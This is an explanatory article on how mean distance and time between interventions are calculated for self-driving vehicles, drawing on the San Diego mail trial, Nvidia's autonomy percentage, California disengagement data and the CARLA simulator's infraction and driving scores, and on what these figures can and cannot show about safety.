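# Time and distance without intervention as measures of autonomous driving, and what they can show about safety

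## Supervised driving and the basic terms

Distance and time without intervention measure how far and how long an autonomous vehicle drives before someone has to take over. Engineers use them to track their progress. Journalists, campaigners and regulators also quote them in arguments over whether the vehicles are safe, though this use is more doubtful.

A small deployment in California illustrates where such a number comes from. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving electric vehicle that carried mail across the campus of the University of California, San Diego, in the summer and autumn of 2019. A safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take control at once, supervised every trip, while a second team member took notes. On the way to one of the two colleges it served, the vehicle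 had to pass between metal bollards with about 11 centimetres to spare on either side, and the safety driver quite often took over there. An onboard device logged each time autonomous mode was switched off or on. It recorded 89.9 kilometres of autonomous driving in 6.9 hours, and the team reported an average of one intervention every 380 metres, or one every 106 seconds.

That works out at roughly 235 takeovers in 53 round trips. Some happened at the bollards, where the gap was narrow. Others clustered around intersections, construction sites and paths full of pedestrians. The 380-metre average counts them all alike, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell a careful squeeze through a gap from a narrowly avoided collision.

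An intervention, in the broad sense, is anything an overseer does to take control from the driving system or correct it. Disengagement is a narrower term for switching off autonomous mode. Until the rules of April 2026, California law also defined disengagements and required companies to report them.

### Who can intervene, and why people count

The overseer is whoever or whatever decides when to interrupt the system. On test vehicles it is usually a safety driver. When Uber and the British company Wayve opened a robotaxi service in London in September 2026, each car had a licensed private hire driver on board to monitor it and take over if necessary (Clark, *Robo-taxis take to London streets as passengers get access to Uber-Wayve autonomous*). The owner of an ordinary car with a driver-assistance feature can take over just as quickly, but has no special training and no colleague to take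 notes.

A driverless vehicle may instead have a remote operator, who may give only remote assistance, meaning advice or permission without directly steering the vehicle. Whether such advice counts as an intervention depends on who is counting. SAE International, the engineering body behind the industry's standard terms, added definitions for remote support only in its 2021 revision, as its *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains. In a simulator there may be no person at all. An expert driving program can take over, or a fixed rule can end the run, for instance at the first collision.

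People count interventions mainly because crashes are too rare to be a useful guide. Paz and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that autonomous vehicles would need tens to hundreds of years to demonstrate their reliability compared with human drivers in terms of deaths and injuries, and they ask how to measure progress in the meantime. Their own vehicle had about 235 interventions in roughly one working day of autonomous driving.

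Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes five rides in San Francisco in the autumn of 2026: three with Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, one with Amazon's Zoox and one with Tesla. The only apparent mistake was a minor one by the Zoox car. The article argues that a passenger should by now expect no mistakes in a typical ride, or even in a hundred, so the passenger learns very little from a flawless trip.

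Logging an intervention also takes little effort. *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes a logging application built as a student project at the chip maker Nvidia. In the test car, a pilot sits at the wheel and a co-pilot keeps the log. When the pilot steers or brakes, the application detects the takeover and opens a form on a tablet, with questions about the cause, the car's location and the comfort of the ride. The car cannot return to autonomous mode until someone submits the form.

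The result is also easy to understand, or seems to be. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a statement by an advocacy group, compared the California figures for 2025, which were 646 miles per disengagement for Nuro, a developer of self-driving software, 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox. The group's privacy director called it "frightening" that Uber would put Nuro's technology on the road after so little testing and such poor results. But California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release in which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the data, warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The companies have also had doubts for years. When the state published averages of 13,219 miles for Waymo and 12,221 for its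 then rival Cruise, Claims Journal (2020) noted that some of the biggest firms in the field questioned the value of the data.

*Uber Robotaxis Are Now Driving Without Humans* (Miles, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid began testing a new generation of robotaxis on Californian roads with no safety driver. The 646 miles can't show whether that was reckless, because they came from supervised testing the year before and don't measure what would have happened if the safety drivers had not intervened.

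### Fault, intervention, crash and harm

Reports about self-driving cars tend to conflate four events. A fault is a mistake or failure of the driving system. An intervention is an action an overseer takes, often in response to a fault or the fear of one. A crash is a collision, and harm is injury or death. They can happen in that order, but each can also happen without the next.

Driverless cars provide clear cases of faults that a count of safety-driver takeovers would miss, because there is no safety driver. The Standard's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* reports that three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" and temporarily barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said the incident caused no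 injuries or collisions. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* had earlier described a couple whose Waymo drove them through a construction zone, and cited records of seven cases on Bay Area roads in a single day. Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars.

Some faults also occur without a takeover when someone is at the wheel. Mehta and colleagues explain that the co-pilot in Nvidia's test cars pressed a separate button to log an "event" when the car made a manoeuvre unpleasant enough to record but the pilot left it in control. A count of disengagements leaves these events out.

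A safety driver had to, or chose to, intervene during the first ride that London's robotaxis gave to a British journalist, and there was no crash. Eastern Eye's *Uber’s robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* reports that the car was pulling away on a narrow side road when the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded, and the safety driver took control for a few seconds. Wayve said it was confident that its system would have handled the situation. In the version that Origo's *Az Uber útnak indította az első önvezető taxikat* (2026) took from the BBC, the company said only that the system would probably have reacted properly. The takeover is logged as one intervention whether or not the car needed help, so the log can't be used to determine whether it did. Another demonstration that week also had a brief takeover, at an intersection near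 Big Ben. In The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, a Wayve manager said this is exactly why the company starts with safety operators.

Some interventions follow no fault at all. The form in the Nvidia cars offered "End of Drive" as a cause, next to "Safety Issue".

Crashes that hurt nobody are common. If the San Diego mail vehicle had clipped a bollard at its walkway limit of 2 metres per second, it would very probably have caused no injuries. Analysts therefore count crashes and injuries separately, and the two counts can be quite different. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, for the finding that Waymo's cars had roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. It also cites Waymo's own claim of a 94 percent reduction in accidents with serious injuries.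 These figures measure different outcomes and come from different analyses, so they are not interchangeable, and the gap between them is not a reliable measurement.

A self-driving car can injure its safety driver without crashing. Engadget also describes an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, which used American workplace-safety data to examine dozens of injuries among people test-driving Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2025. They suffered sprains and whiplash when the cars stopped suddenly, often for debris that was not there. The data are incomplete because the reporting rules are narrow, but they are enough to show that such injuries happen.

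### Who has to watch the road

The meaning of a takeover depends on whether the driver or the system was responsible for watching the road. The usual scheme for dividing this responsibility is SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for interventions.

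At Level 2 the system handles both steering and speed, but the human is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says the driver must supervise the system whenever it is on and always be ready to take control, with or without a warning.

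At Level 3, the system does all of the driving while it is on, and the person need not watch the road but must take over when prompted. The standard's term for this person is "fallback-ready user", as reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) notes that an inattentive driver gets some time to prepare before taking over. A Level 4 system must deal with any trouble without relying on a person to take over. Someone may still have to drive to reach a destination outside the system's limits, but not to keep the vehicle safe within them.

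The levels describe the role the design gives each party, regardless of what people actually do. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects the road while using a Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. The levels also do not describe how a company tests its vehicles. Nuro designed its software for Level 4, but its test cars had safety drivers for years.

A takeover therefore means something different at Levels 2, 3 and 4. For the owner of a Level 2 car, taking over is part of normal driving. At Level 3, a takeover on request means the system is working as designed. In a Level 4 prototype, the safety driver provides help that won't be available once the company removes that person, so takeovers there bear most directly on whether the system is ready to operate without a safety driver.

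Any such system also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A distance between interventions means little without the ODD. The San Diego vehicle never drove on a freeway. Even within its small domain, the average distance between interventions fell from 414 metres in summer to 283 in autumn. Paz and colleagues attribute the drop to heavier traffic and crowds of students moving in. Understanding Robots discounts its own smooth rides for similar reasons. The Zoox rides ended at one of about a dozen destinations the company had picked, while Tesla covered a huge stretch of the Bay Area but kept a safety driver in every car.

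### Driving in a simulator

Much testing takes place in simulation. *CARLA* (2017) presented a free, open-source simulator of that name for urban driving, with virtual towns, traffic, pedestrians and changeable weather. The driving program sends commands for steering, throttle and brake, and the simulator moves the car and returns what its sensors would register from the new position. This is called closed-loop simulation, because the system's actions determine its next sensor readings. A recording of a real drive is not closed-loop, since the footage stays the same even if the program brakes. Simulation also spares researchers the cost of a real car and lets them test scenes too dangerous to stage on a street, such as a child running in front of the vehicle.

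In the 2017 tests, no human stood ready to take over. When a car hit something or drove on the sidewalk, the simulator automatically recorded the fault as an infraction, and the run continued. The run still counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time. The researchers used a different rule to train one of their three driving programs, ending the run when the car collided with an obstacle. How far a simulated car drives "without interruption" therefore depends partly on the rule for when to interrupt it.

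Both on the road and in the simulator, how much human help a system needs in a given domain is a separate question from how safe it is with and without that help. A nervous safety driver can intervene often in a car that would have hurt nobody, and a driverless car can enter a construction site without anyone recording a takeover.

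## How time and distance between interventions are calculated

The usual measures of how much human help a self-driving car needs come from reliability engineering. To estimate how long a machine runs between failures, engineers divide the total running time of all the machines tested by the total number of failures. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence equipment, gives this ratio as the customary estimate of the mean time between failures.

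Paz and colleagues, who ran the mail vehicle in San Diego, counted interventions instead of failures and divided distance as well as time by the count. This gives the mean distance between interventions (MDBI) and the mean time between interventions (MTBI). They calculated each of them for autonomous and for manual driving:

- Autonomous MDBI = distance driven in autonomous mode ÷ number of interventions
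- Autonomous MTBI = time driven in autonomous mode ÷ number of interventions
- Manual MDBI = distance driven by hand ÷ number of interventions
- Manual MTBI = time driven by hand ÷ number of interventions

The manual versions of MDBI and MTBI have confusing names, because they measure the average length of an intervention, not the gap between two. Without a qualifier, MDBI and MTBI mean the autonomous versions.

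The calculation requires an exact record of when the system was on. The mail vehicle logged this automatically, avoiding the errors people make when they record it by hand. The team calculated the distance travelled between two moments by adding up the distances between the vehicle's successive positions. They could also have added up its speed multiplied by each short time interval, but the vehicle's laser-based positioning was precise enough to use directly.

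### The San Diego mail trial

The seasonal results, rounded, were as follows.

| Period | Autonomous MDBI | Autonomous MTBI | Manual MDBI | Manual MTBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 414 m | 114 s | 24.0 m | 12.8 s |
| Autumn 2019 | 283 m | 84 s | 19.3 m | 11.5 s |
| Both | 380 m | 106 s | 22.8 m | 12.5 s |

On average, the safety driver drove for 22.8 metres or 12.5 seconds before handing back control. The vehicle averaged about 3.6 metres per second when driving itself and half that under manual control, which is consistent with takeovers happening at tight spots such as the bollards. The safety driver was therefore in control for about 10 percent of the time but less than 6 percent of the distance. Someone describing the trial could accurately call the vehicle either 90 or 94 percent autonomous.

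*Lessons Learned From Deploying Autonomous Vehicles at UC San Diego* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2019) reported higher figures from the same group's first tests, with typical values of 530 metres and 2.6 minutes per intervention. The lower average in the mail trial does not necessarily mean that the vehicle got worse, since early tests and regular mail rounds are different tasks.

The team attributed the autumn drop in MDBI, of almost a third, to the busier campus. The same safety driver performed all the interventions in both seasons, so a change to a more cautious driver can't explain it. New software may have contributed, since the team noted that releases affect the overall averages. The autumn sample was also small. Based on the published averages, the vehicle covered roughly 73 kilometres in summer but only 17 in autumn, when there were about 60 takeovers. The overall MDBI of 380 metres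 therefore mostly reflects summer driving. A simple average of the two seasons would be 349 metres.

The team split its data by road type because a different mix of roads can change the average even if the software stays the same. They distinguished "dynamic" roads, such as alleys and pedestrian walkways without marked lanes, from regular roads, freeways, and private or test roads. The round trip to Warren College was 1,903 metres long, with 22 percent on dynamic roads, while the trip to Sixth College was 1,588 metres, with 58 percent on dynamic roads. If the mailing center had sent more of its mail to Sixth College, the vehicle would have spent more of its time among pedestrians, and its MDBI would probably have fallen.

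*Autonomous vehicles for micro-mobility* (Christensen, Paz and colleagues, 2021) also maps where interventions happened. The software divides the route into one-metre squares and adds one to the nearest square's count each time the safety driver takes over. It then divides every count by the highest count on the map, so the values run from 0 to 1. The onboard engineer's notes helped explain the clusters on the map. The vehicle's wrong predictions of what other people would do were among the main causes of takeovers. In one case, two cyclists were gesturing to the safety driver to settle who should go first, because they assumed the safety driver was driving.

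Such a map is more useful to an engineer than an average because it shows which places to investigate. However, the colour scale is relative to the worst square, so colours aren't comparable between maps. The method also doesn't correct for how often the vehicle passed each spot.

### Nvidia's autonomy percentage

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reports a percentage instead of a distance or a time. The team, at Nvidia, trained a neural network to steer a car using images from one front-facing camera. The company later developed this network as PilotNet. Before road tests, the team tested the network in a simulator made from recorded video of about three hours and 100 miles of driving in Monmouth County, New Jersey.

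The network receives a video frame and returns a steering command, and a model of the car's motion calculates where that command would take the car. The simulator then alters the next frame to approximate the view from the new position. If the simulated car is more than one metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back in the centre.

The reset is instantaneous, so the team had to assume how long a real takeover would last. They charged six seconds for each one, to allow for a person to take control, steer back to the centre and restart the system. Their formula is:

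autonomy (%) = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed time in seconds) × 100

"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" gives an example in which 10 interventions in 600 seconds count as 60 seconds, a tenth of the time, so the autonomy is 90 percent. At that rate, a safety driver would have to take over once a minute, or 60 times an hour, although 90 percent autonomy sounds like a car that nearly drives itself.

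Because each intervention always counts as six seconds, the percentage is another way of expressing the time between interventions. A score of 98 percent means one intervention every five minutes, 99 percent means one every ten minutes, and 99.9 percent means one every 100 minutes. Near the top of the scale, very different systems therefore get almost the same score. A car that needs an intervention every six seconds scores zero, and one that needs them more often gets a negative score.

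Nvidia assumed six seconds per takeover, but the San Diego team measured about twice as much. At 12.5 seconds per takeover, Nvidia's example would score 79 percent instead of 90. The situations differ, because the safety driver on campus often had to steer through a gap or past pedestrians, while Nvidia's imaginary driver only had to return to the middle of the lane. But even returning to the middle may take longer than six seconds. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), an experiment with a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of private road, moving the car back to the centre for the next attempt took about ten seconds.

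The one-metre limit is also a choice, and a stricter or looser limit could change the score considerably. *DrivingBench* (2026), a test in which general-purpose AI models drove a Toyota Corolla around a short course, measures progress instead, and counts it only while the car is within four metres of the course's centre line. With a three-metre limit, one attempt that swung wide before recovering would have scored 17 percent instead of 49. Nvidia's rule covers only sideways drift, which suits a network that only steers, but the safety driver of a real car will take over for many other reasons.

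In its road tests, Nvidia measured the share of time the car steered itself. This was about 98 percent on a typical drive from the company's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway without any interventions. Because the 98 percent was measured, it doesn't depend on the assumption that each intervention takes six seconds, but it can't be converted into a time between interventions without the number of interventions.

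The same problem affects an older result. Christensen and colleagues recall that a Carnegie Mellon University car traveled 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in 1995, 98.2 percent of them autonomously. The remaining 51 or so miles of manual driving could have been a few long stretches or thousands of brief corrections. The percentage is close to Nvidia's, but the two cars could have needed help at different rates.

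Some studies still measure intervention as a share of time. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) tested a driver-assistance feature that learns from its driver's corrections. Its intervention rate is the share of each drive during which the driver was using a pedal or had overridden the set speed. The researchers measured these durations, so they didn't have to assume a fixed length, such as six seconds, for each intervention. This share is a good measure of the driver's workload, but it doesn't show how often the driver intervened, because one long correction can count for as much as twenty short ones.

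### When time and distance disagree

Mean distance between interventions (MDBI) equals mean time between interventions (MTBI) multiplied by the car's average speed in autonomous mode. The ranking of two systems that drive at different speeds can therefore depend on which measure is used.

Suppose one car drives at 10 metres per second and needs a takeover every 300 seconds, while another drives at 5 metres per second and needs one every 500 seconds. The faster car covers 3,000 metres between takeovers and the slower one covers 2,500, so it is correct to rank the faster car higher by distance and lower by time.

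Which measure matters depends on the purpose. On a 6-kilometre trip, the faster car would need two takeovers on average and the slower car 2.4, so a company that sells trips might prefer the faster one. Over an eight-hour shift, the faster car would need 96 takeovers and the slower one about 58, so a company that has to staff the vehicles with safety drivers might prefer the slower one. Neither measure shows which car is safer, because the example doesn't include the reasons for the takeovers.

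The San Diego results show this effect to a small degree. Between summer and autumn, the distance between interventions fell by 32 percent and the time by 26 percent, because the vehicle drove slightly more slowly in the autumn. Quoting only the time would therefore make the decline look smaller. Publishing both figures, or one of them with the average speed, would prevent this.

In the extreme case, a car is parked at the roadside for an hour with its system switched on until someone takes over to move it. Its MTBI is 3,600 seconds, 34 times the San Diego vehicle's average, and its MDBI is zero. If nobody takes over, the MTBI has no finite value, and the MDBI is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Nvidia's formula would give the parked car 100 percent if it stood in the middle of its lane.

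An overly cautious car that waits a long time at every crossing gains time without intervention, much as a parked car would, because little can go wrong while it waits. Distance is the better measure here because standing still adds nothing to it. Distance may still favor a car that creeps along at walking pace, however, since driving that slowly could give its safety driver fewer reasons to step in.

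Road tests in Las Vegas suggest that looking only at the distance between safety takeovers can hide worse driving in other respects. *TreeIRL* (2025) compared four planning programs, which decide when a car should speed up or brake, in Hyundai cars on public roads. One program, DriveIRL, went 1.43 miles between safety takeovers. DriveIRL-Safe, a version with an added safety filter, went 6.76 miles, but the test team flagged it for driving too slowly every 2.84 miles, twice as often as the original.

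Some tests account for slowness in the score. *DrivingBench* counts only the furthest point a car reaches along the course, so stopping or driving the wrong way adds nothing to the score. One CARLA scoring method cuts a car's score by 30 percent each time it drives too slowly, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026).

### Choices that change the number

The formulas are simple, but two teams could calculate very different averages from the same recordings. The largest differences come from what each team counts as an intervention.

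The program TreeIRL drove 268.4 miles in Las Vegas, and its safety driver took over because of unsafe behaviour once every 17.9 miles. For the same drives, the figure would have been 67.1 miles if the team had counted only takeovers to prevent a traffic-light violation, and 2.4 miles if it had counted every uncomfortable moment, with or without a takeover. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) provides a good model because its analysis of California's records defines the event as any exit from autonomous mode, with or without a crash, before giving rates per thousand miles. It also advises against mixing collisions into the same count, because they are rarer and more severe.

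Teams must also decide which driving to leave out. Nvidia's road figure excluded turns and lane changes. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, the safety driver could cancel a training run that ended for a reason other than bad driving, usually because another driver wanted to use the road. This makes sense in training, because the program shouldn't be trained to treat those runs as failures. But if the same practice were used for a published average, the testers would decide which takeovers were the car's fault.

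Researchers also have to choose when to restart the clock after a takeover. In San Diego, it restarted when the safety driver switched the system back on, so manual driving didn't count. Including it would have raised the distance from 380 to 403 metres and the time from 106 to 119 seconds. The place where the system restarts may matter more. A safety driver who gives control back in the middle of a difficult intersection may have to take over again a moment later, while one who waits until the car is through will record a single intervention. In *LaND* (2020), a study of a small robot that drives along sidewalks, a person steered the robot back onto the sidewalk by remote control before restarting it. The robot never had to recover by itself, so its average applies only to driving from a good starting position.

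The MDBI also depends on whether takeovers that happen close together are counted separately. Suppose a car covers 10 kilometres with ten takeovers, five of them caused by the same problem in one set of roadworks. The MDBI is 1 kilometre if all ten are counted, but about 1.7 kilometres if the team treats those five as a single event. Counting all five is right for measuring the safety driver's workload, but counting them as one may be better for estimating how many separate problems the engineers have left to fix, as long as the team states its rule, for example that takeovers less than 30 seconds apart belong together.

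Clusters also weaken the usual interpretation of the average. Roltsch (2024), a reliability engineer, points out that testers who use the simple ratio assume a constant rate of failure. If interventions occurred at a constant rate, the gaps between them would follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones, and testers could calculate from the average alone how often a car should complete any given distance without an intervention. The San Diego vehicle would then have completed a round trip to Sixth College without a takeover about once or twice in a hundred attempts. But its takeovers clustered in certain places and were more frequent in autumn, so the constant rate is at best a rough approximation.

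The average distance between interventions can be far from the length of a typical run. The sidewalk robot averaged 87.5 metres, but only a third of its runs were longer than 50 metres. The median, the length that half of the runs exceed, must therefore have been below 50 metres. If the rate of intervention had been constant, with the same average, more than half of the runs would have been longer than 50 metres. A few very long runs pulled the average up, including one of over 400 metres in a test that covered only 2.3 kilometres. The average is enough to estimate the total number of interventions over a long distance, but someone planning how often to help the robot needs the median or, better still, the whole distribution.

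The average distance between interventions is easy to miscalculate when a run ends without a takeover. Suppose a car needs help after 200 metres, needs it again after another 400, and then drives the last 900 metres to its destination alone. The ordinary formula divides the total of 1,500 metres by two interventions, which gives 750 metres. This is sensible here because it includes the final stretch without counting the arrival as an intervention. Averaging only the gaps that end in a takeover gives 300 metres, because it leaves out the final 900. Counting the arrival as an intervention gives 500. An analyst using Nvidia's logging form could make this last mistake by forgetting to filter out the "End of Drive" entries.

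*Learning to Drive in a Day* seems to calculate distance per intervention inconsistently in one of its results tables. The test road was 250 metres long. A program that steered at random needed 34 interventions, or one every 7.35 metres, and a program that only drove straight needed 11, or one every 22.7 metres. Both results are consistent with dividing the full 250 metres by the number of interventions. A trained program needed one intervention, but its entry is 143.2 metres. Either the test stopped there or the remaining 107 metres didn't count. In both cases, the entry is more than 40 percent lower than the 250 metres that one intervention over the full road would give.

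The same issue comes up with larger fleets, where cars enter and leave testing at different times. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), which studied four companies' records from California, therefore counted each car's disengagements only in the months when it was active and compared them with its mileage over time. This way, months a car spent in the garage aren't mistaken for months of driving without help.

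The formulas are undefined when there are no interventions, because they divide by the number of interventions. Paz and colleagues let the autonomous MDBI and MTBI go to infinity in this case and set the manual versions to zero. Infinity is a reasonable value for an ideal car but a poor description of a short test. The best program in *Learning to Drive in a Day* completed its 250 metres without an intervention, and the paper's table marks this result with a dash, which avoids implying an infinite distance between interventions.

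Inverting the ratio also avoids the division by zero. Christensen and colleagues also reported the San Diego results this way, as 0.0026 interventions per metre, and noted that the ideal value is zero. But a car would score zero whether it had driven 250 metres or 250,000 kilometres without intervention.

*TreeIRL* reports events that never happened in a better way. Its table gives the distance driven with a "greater than" sign, so zero takeovers for vehicles cutting in becomes ">268.4" miles per event. This shows readers how much driving is behind the result, but it is not a guaranteed minimum, since a car that needs help every 100 miles on average will sometimes go 268 miles without it by luck. An entry based on one event can also look almost the same as an entry based on none. DriveIRL-Safe drove 87.9 miles in total, and its entry for takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead is also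 87.9 miles, so that average is based on a single event.

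## How CARLA and later simulators score uninterrupted driving

CARLA's standard tests record infractions rather than interventions, because nobody supervises the car. Researchers divide the distance driven by the number of infractions and use the result much as road testers use the mean distance between interventions. Some other simulator studies add a human or automated supervisor.

A safety driver usually acts before a fault does any damage, so an intervention is partly a guess about what would have happened next. A simulation can continue until a collision happens. Its log therefore contains no false alarms from a nervous safety driver, but it also omits near misses, such as a car passing within a few centimetres of a pedestrian.

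### Kilometres between infractions in 2017

*CARLA* compared three ways of building a driving program. In the modular pipeline, a neural network labels the road, lane markings and obstacles in the camera image, hand-written rules choose a path, and a controller steers along it at a target speed of 20 km/h. The imitation program learned from 14 hours of recorded driving. The reinforcement learning program learned by trial and error over about 12 days of simulated driving, with rewards for progress and penalties for damage and for straying from its lane.

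The researchers developed all three programs in one virtual town and four kinds of weather, then tested them there, in a second town, in two new kinds of weather, and in the new town and new weather together. In the hardest of four tasks, the car had to drive among moving cars and pedestrians to a destination that was on average 770 metres away in the first town and 360 metres away in the second. It succeeded if it arrived within the time needed to drive the best route at 10 km/h.

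The researchers also counted five types of infraction on this task. The car committed one when more than 30 percent of its footprint was over a wrong-way lane or over the sidewalk, or when it touched a fixed object, another car or a pedestrian. Each cell of the table gives the kilometres driven per infraction for the modular pipeline, the imitation program and the reinforcement learning program, in that order.

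| Infraction | Familiar town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way lane | 10.2 / 33.4 / 0.18 | 16.1 / 57.3 / 0.09 | 0.45 / 1.12 / 0.23 | 0.40 / 0.78 / 0.21 |
| Sidewalk | 18.3 / 12.9 / 0.75 | 24.2 / >57 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.76 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.81 / 0.48 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 10.0 / 5.38 / 0.42 | 16.1 / 4.05 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.40 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.28 / 0.25 |
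| Hitting a car | 16.4 / 3.26 / 0.58 | 20.2 / 1.86 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.37 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 18.9 / 6.35 / 17.8 | 20.4 / 11.2 / 20.6 | 1.40 / 1.88 / 2.55 | 1.46 / 1.41 / 2.99 |

The table lists five infraction rates but no total, so the distances here come from adding the rates together. In familiar conditions, the pipeline committed an infraction every 2.7 kilometres on average, the imitation program every 1.3 kilometres and the reinforcement learning program every 90 metres. In the new town these distances were about 107, 144 and 72 metres. The pipeline's distance shrank to about a twenty-fifth of its earlier value, while its success rate fell only from 77 to 24 percent, so the two measures give very different impressions of how much ability it lost.

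Some of the longest distances depend on very few infractions. In new weather, the imitation program drove 57.3 kilometres per wrong-way infraction and more than 57 per sidewalk infraction. These figures would fit a test of about 57 kilometres with one wrong-way infraction and no sidewalk infractions.

The distances also depend on how the simulator counts infractions. It counts a continuing infraction again every two seconds, so ten seconds on the sidewalk count as five infractions. A car that drove entirely on the sidewalk would cover 11 metres per infraction at 20 km/h and less than 6 at 10 km/h, although the fault is the same. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (2018), which tested another program on the same task, found that its car sometimes slid along a railing beside the road and kept adding to its count of collisions, where a safety driver would have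 taken over once.

Other rules make the results look better than they would on a road. The distance a car drove after a collision still counted. *CARLA* explains that the simulator deleted any pedestrian the car hit and soon created a new one somewhere else, so nobody was left lying in the road for the car to stop for. The programs could also ignore traffic lights and speed limits, so running a red light was not an infraction unless the car hit something.

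In three of the four conditions, the reinforcement learning program hit pedestrians least often per kilometre, although it was the worst driver by most other measures and reached only 7 percent of its destinations even in familiar conditions. *CARLA* suggested that the large penalty for hitting pedestrians could explain the low rate of these collisions.

A repeat of the test makes that result less certain. felipecode (2018) re-ran the two learning programs three times each in a slightly newer version of the simulator and reported the results in *CARLA 0.8.2*, a post on the project's website. In familiar conditions, the reinforcement learning program drove 5.4 kilometres per pedestrian collision instead of 17.8, and the imitation program drove 3.3 instead of 6.35. Their success rates hardly changed, at 7 and 82 percent. The imitation program averaged 50 kilometres between wrong-way infractions,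 with a standard deviation of 23.6 kilometres over the three runs.

According to the post, results vary randomly because the simulator doesn't always load surface textures at the same moment and its pedestrians don't always behave the same way. In one pair of otherwise identical runs, two pedestrians bumped into each other in only one run, which made the car wait and changed everything that followed. Chance events like this affect distances between rare infractions far more than they affect success rates, because one extra collision can halve the distance.

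### The Leaderboard and its driving score

CARLA's developers later created the Leaderboard, a public ranking for which teams submit their driving programs. It covers some of what the 2017 test left out, including red lights and stop signs. It also combines progress and infractions in one number, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* calls the driving score:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

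Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction penalty starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as infractions accumulate. Distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score. The overall score is the average over all routes.

Version 1.0 multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor for every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps this method and adds penalties for driving too slowly, for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and for getting stuck in a staged traffic situation for four minutes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the guide to the latest version, replaces the multiplication with a sum:

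infraction penalty = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of each coefficient × its number of infractions)

| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 |
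| Getting stuck in a staged situation | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 |
| Driving too slowly, at worst | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 |

For a single infraction, the two methods give almost the same result. One vehicle collision leaves 60 percent of the score under the old method and 58.8 percent under the new one. With more collisions, the results diverge:

| What the car does | Score in 1.0 and 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
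|---|---|---|
| Completes the route, hits two vehicles | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Completes the route, hits five vehicles | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| Completes the route, hits ten vehicles | 0.6 | 12.5 |
| Stops halfway, no infractions | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Under both methods, a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores higher than one that finishes the route after hitting two vehicles, which seems reasonable if the aim is to discourage crashes. But a car that finishes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as the car that stops halfway.

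The ranking changes if the cars are scored by distance per infraction. Suppose the route is 10 kilometres long. The car with two collisions averages 5 kilometres per infraction. The other car stops after 5 kilometres with no infractions, so its distance per infraction has no finite value. But someone has to move it, and if that counts as one intervention, it has also driven 5 kilometres per event and the two cars are tied.

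The sum in version 2.1 also removes an incentive for teams with poor programs to make the car stop early. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once every kilometre on the same 10-kilometre route. Under version 2.0, it scores 7.2 if it stops after 2 kilometres and two collisions, but only 0.6 if it finishes the route. Under version 2.1, it scores 8.3 for stopping and 12.5 for finishing.

The sample output in the version 2.1 guide shows a penalty of 0.8 for a run with one red-light infraction, but the formula gives 0.714. The older guides print the same sample, although their factor for a red light is 0.70.

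### When the Leaderboard ends a run

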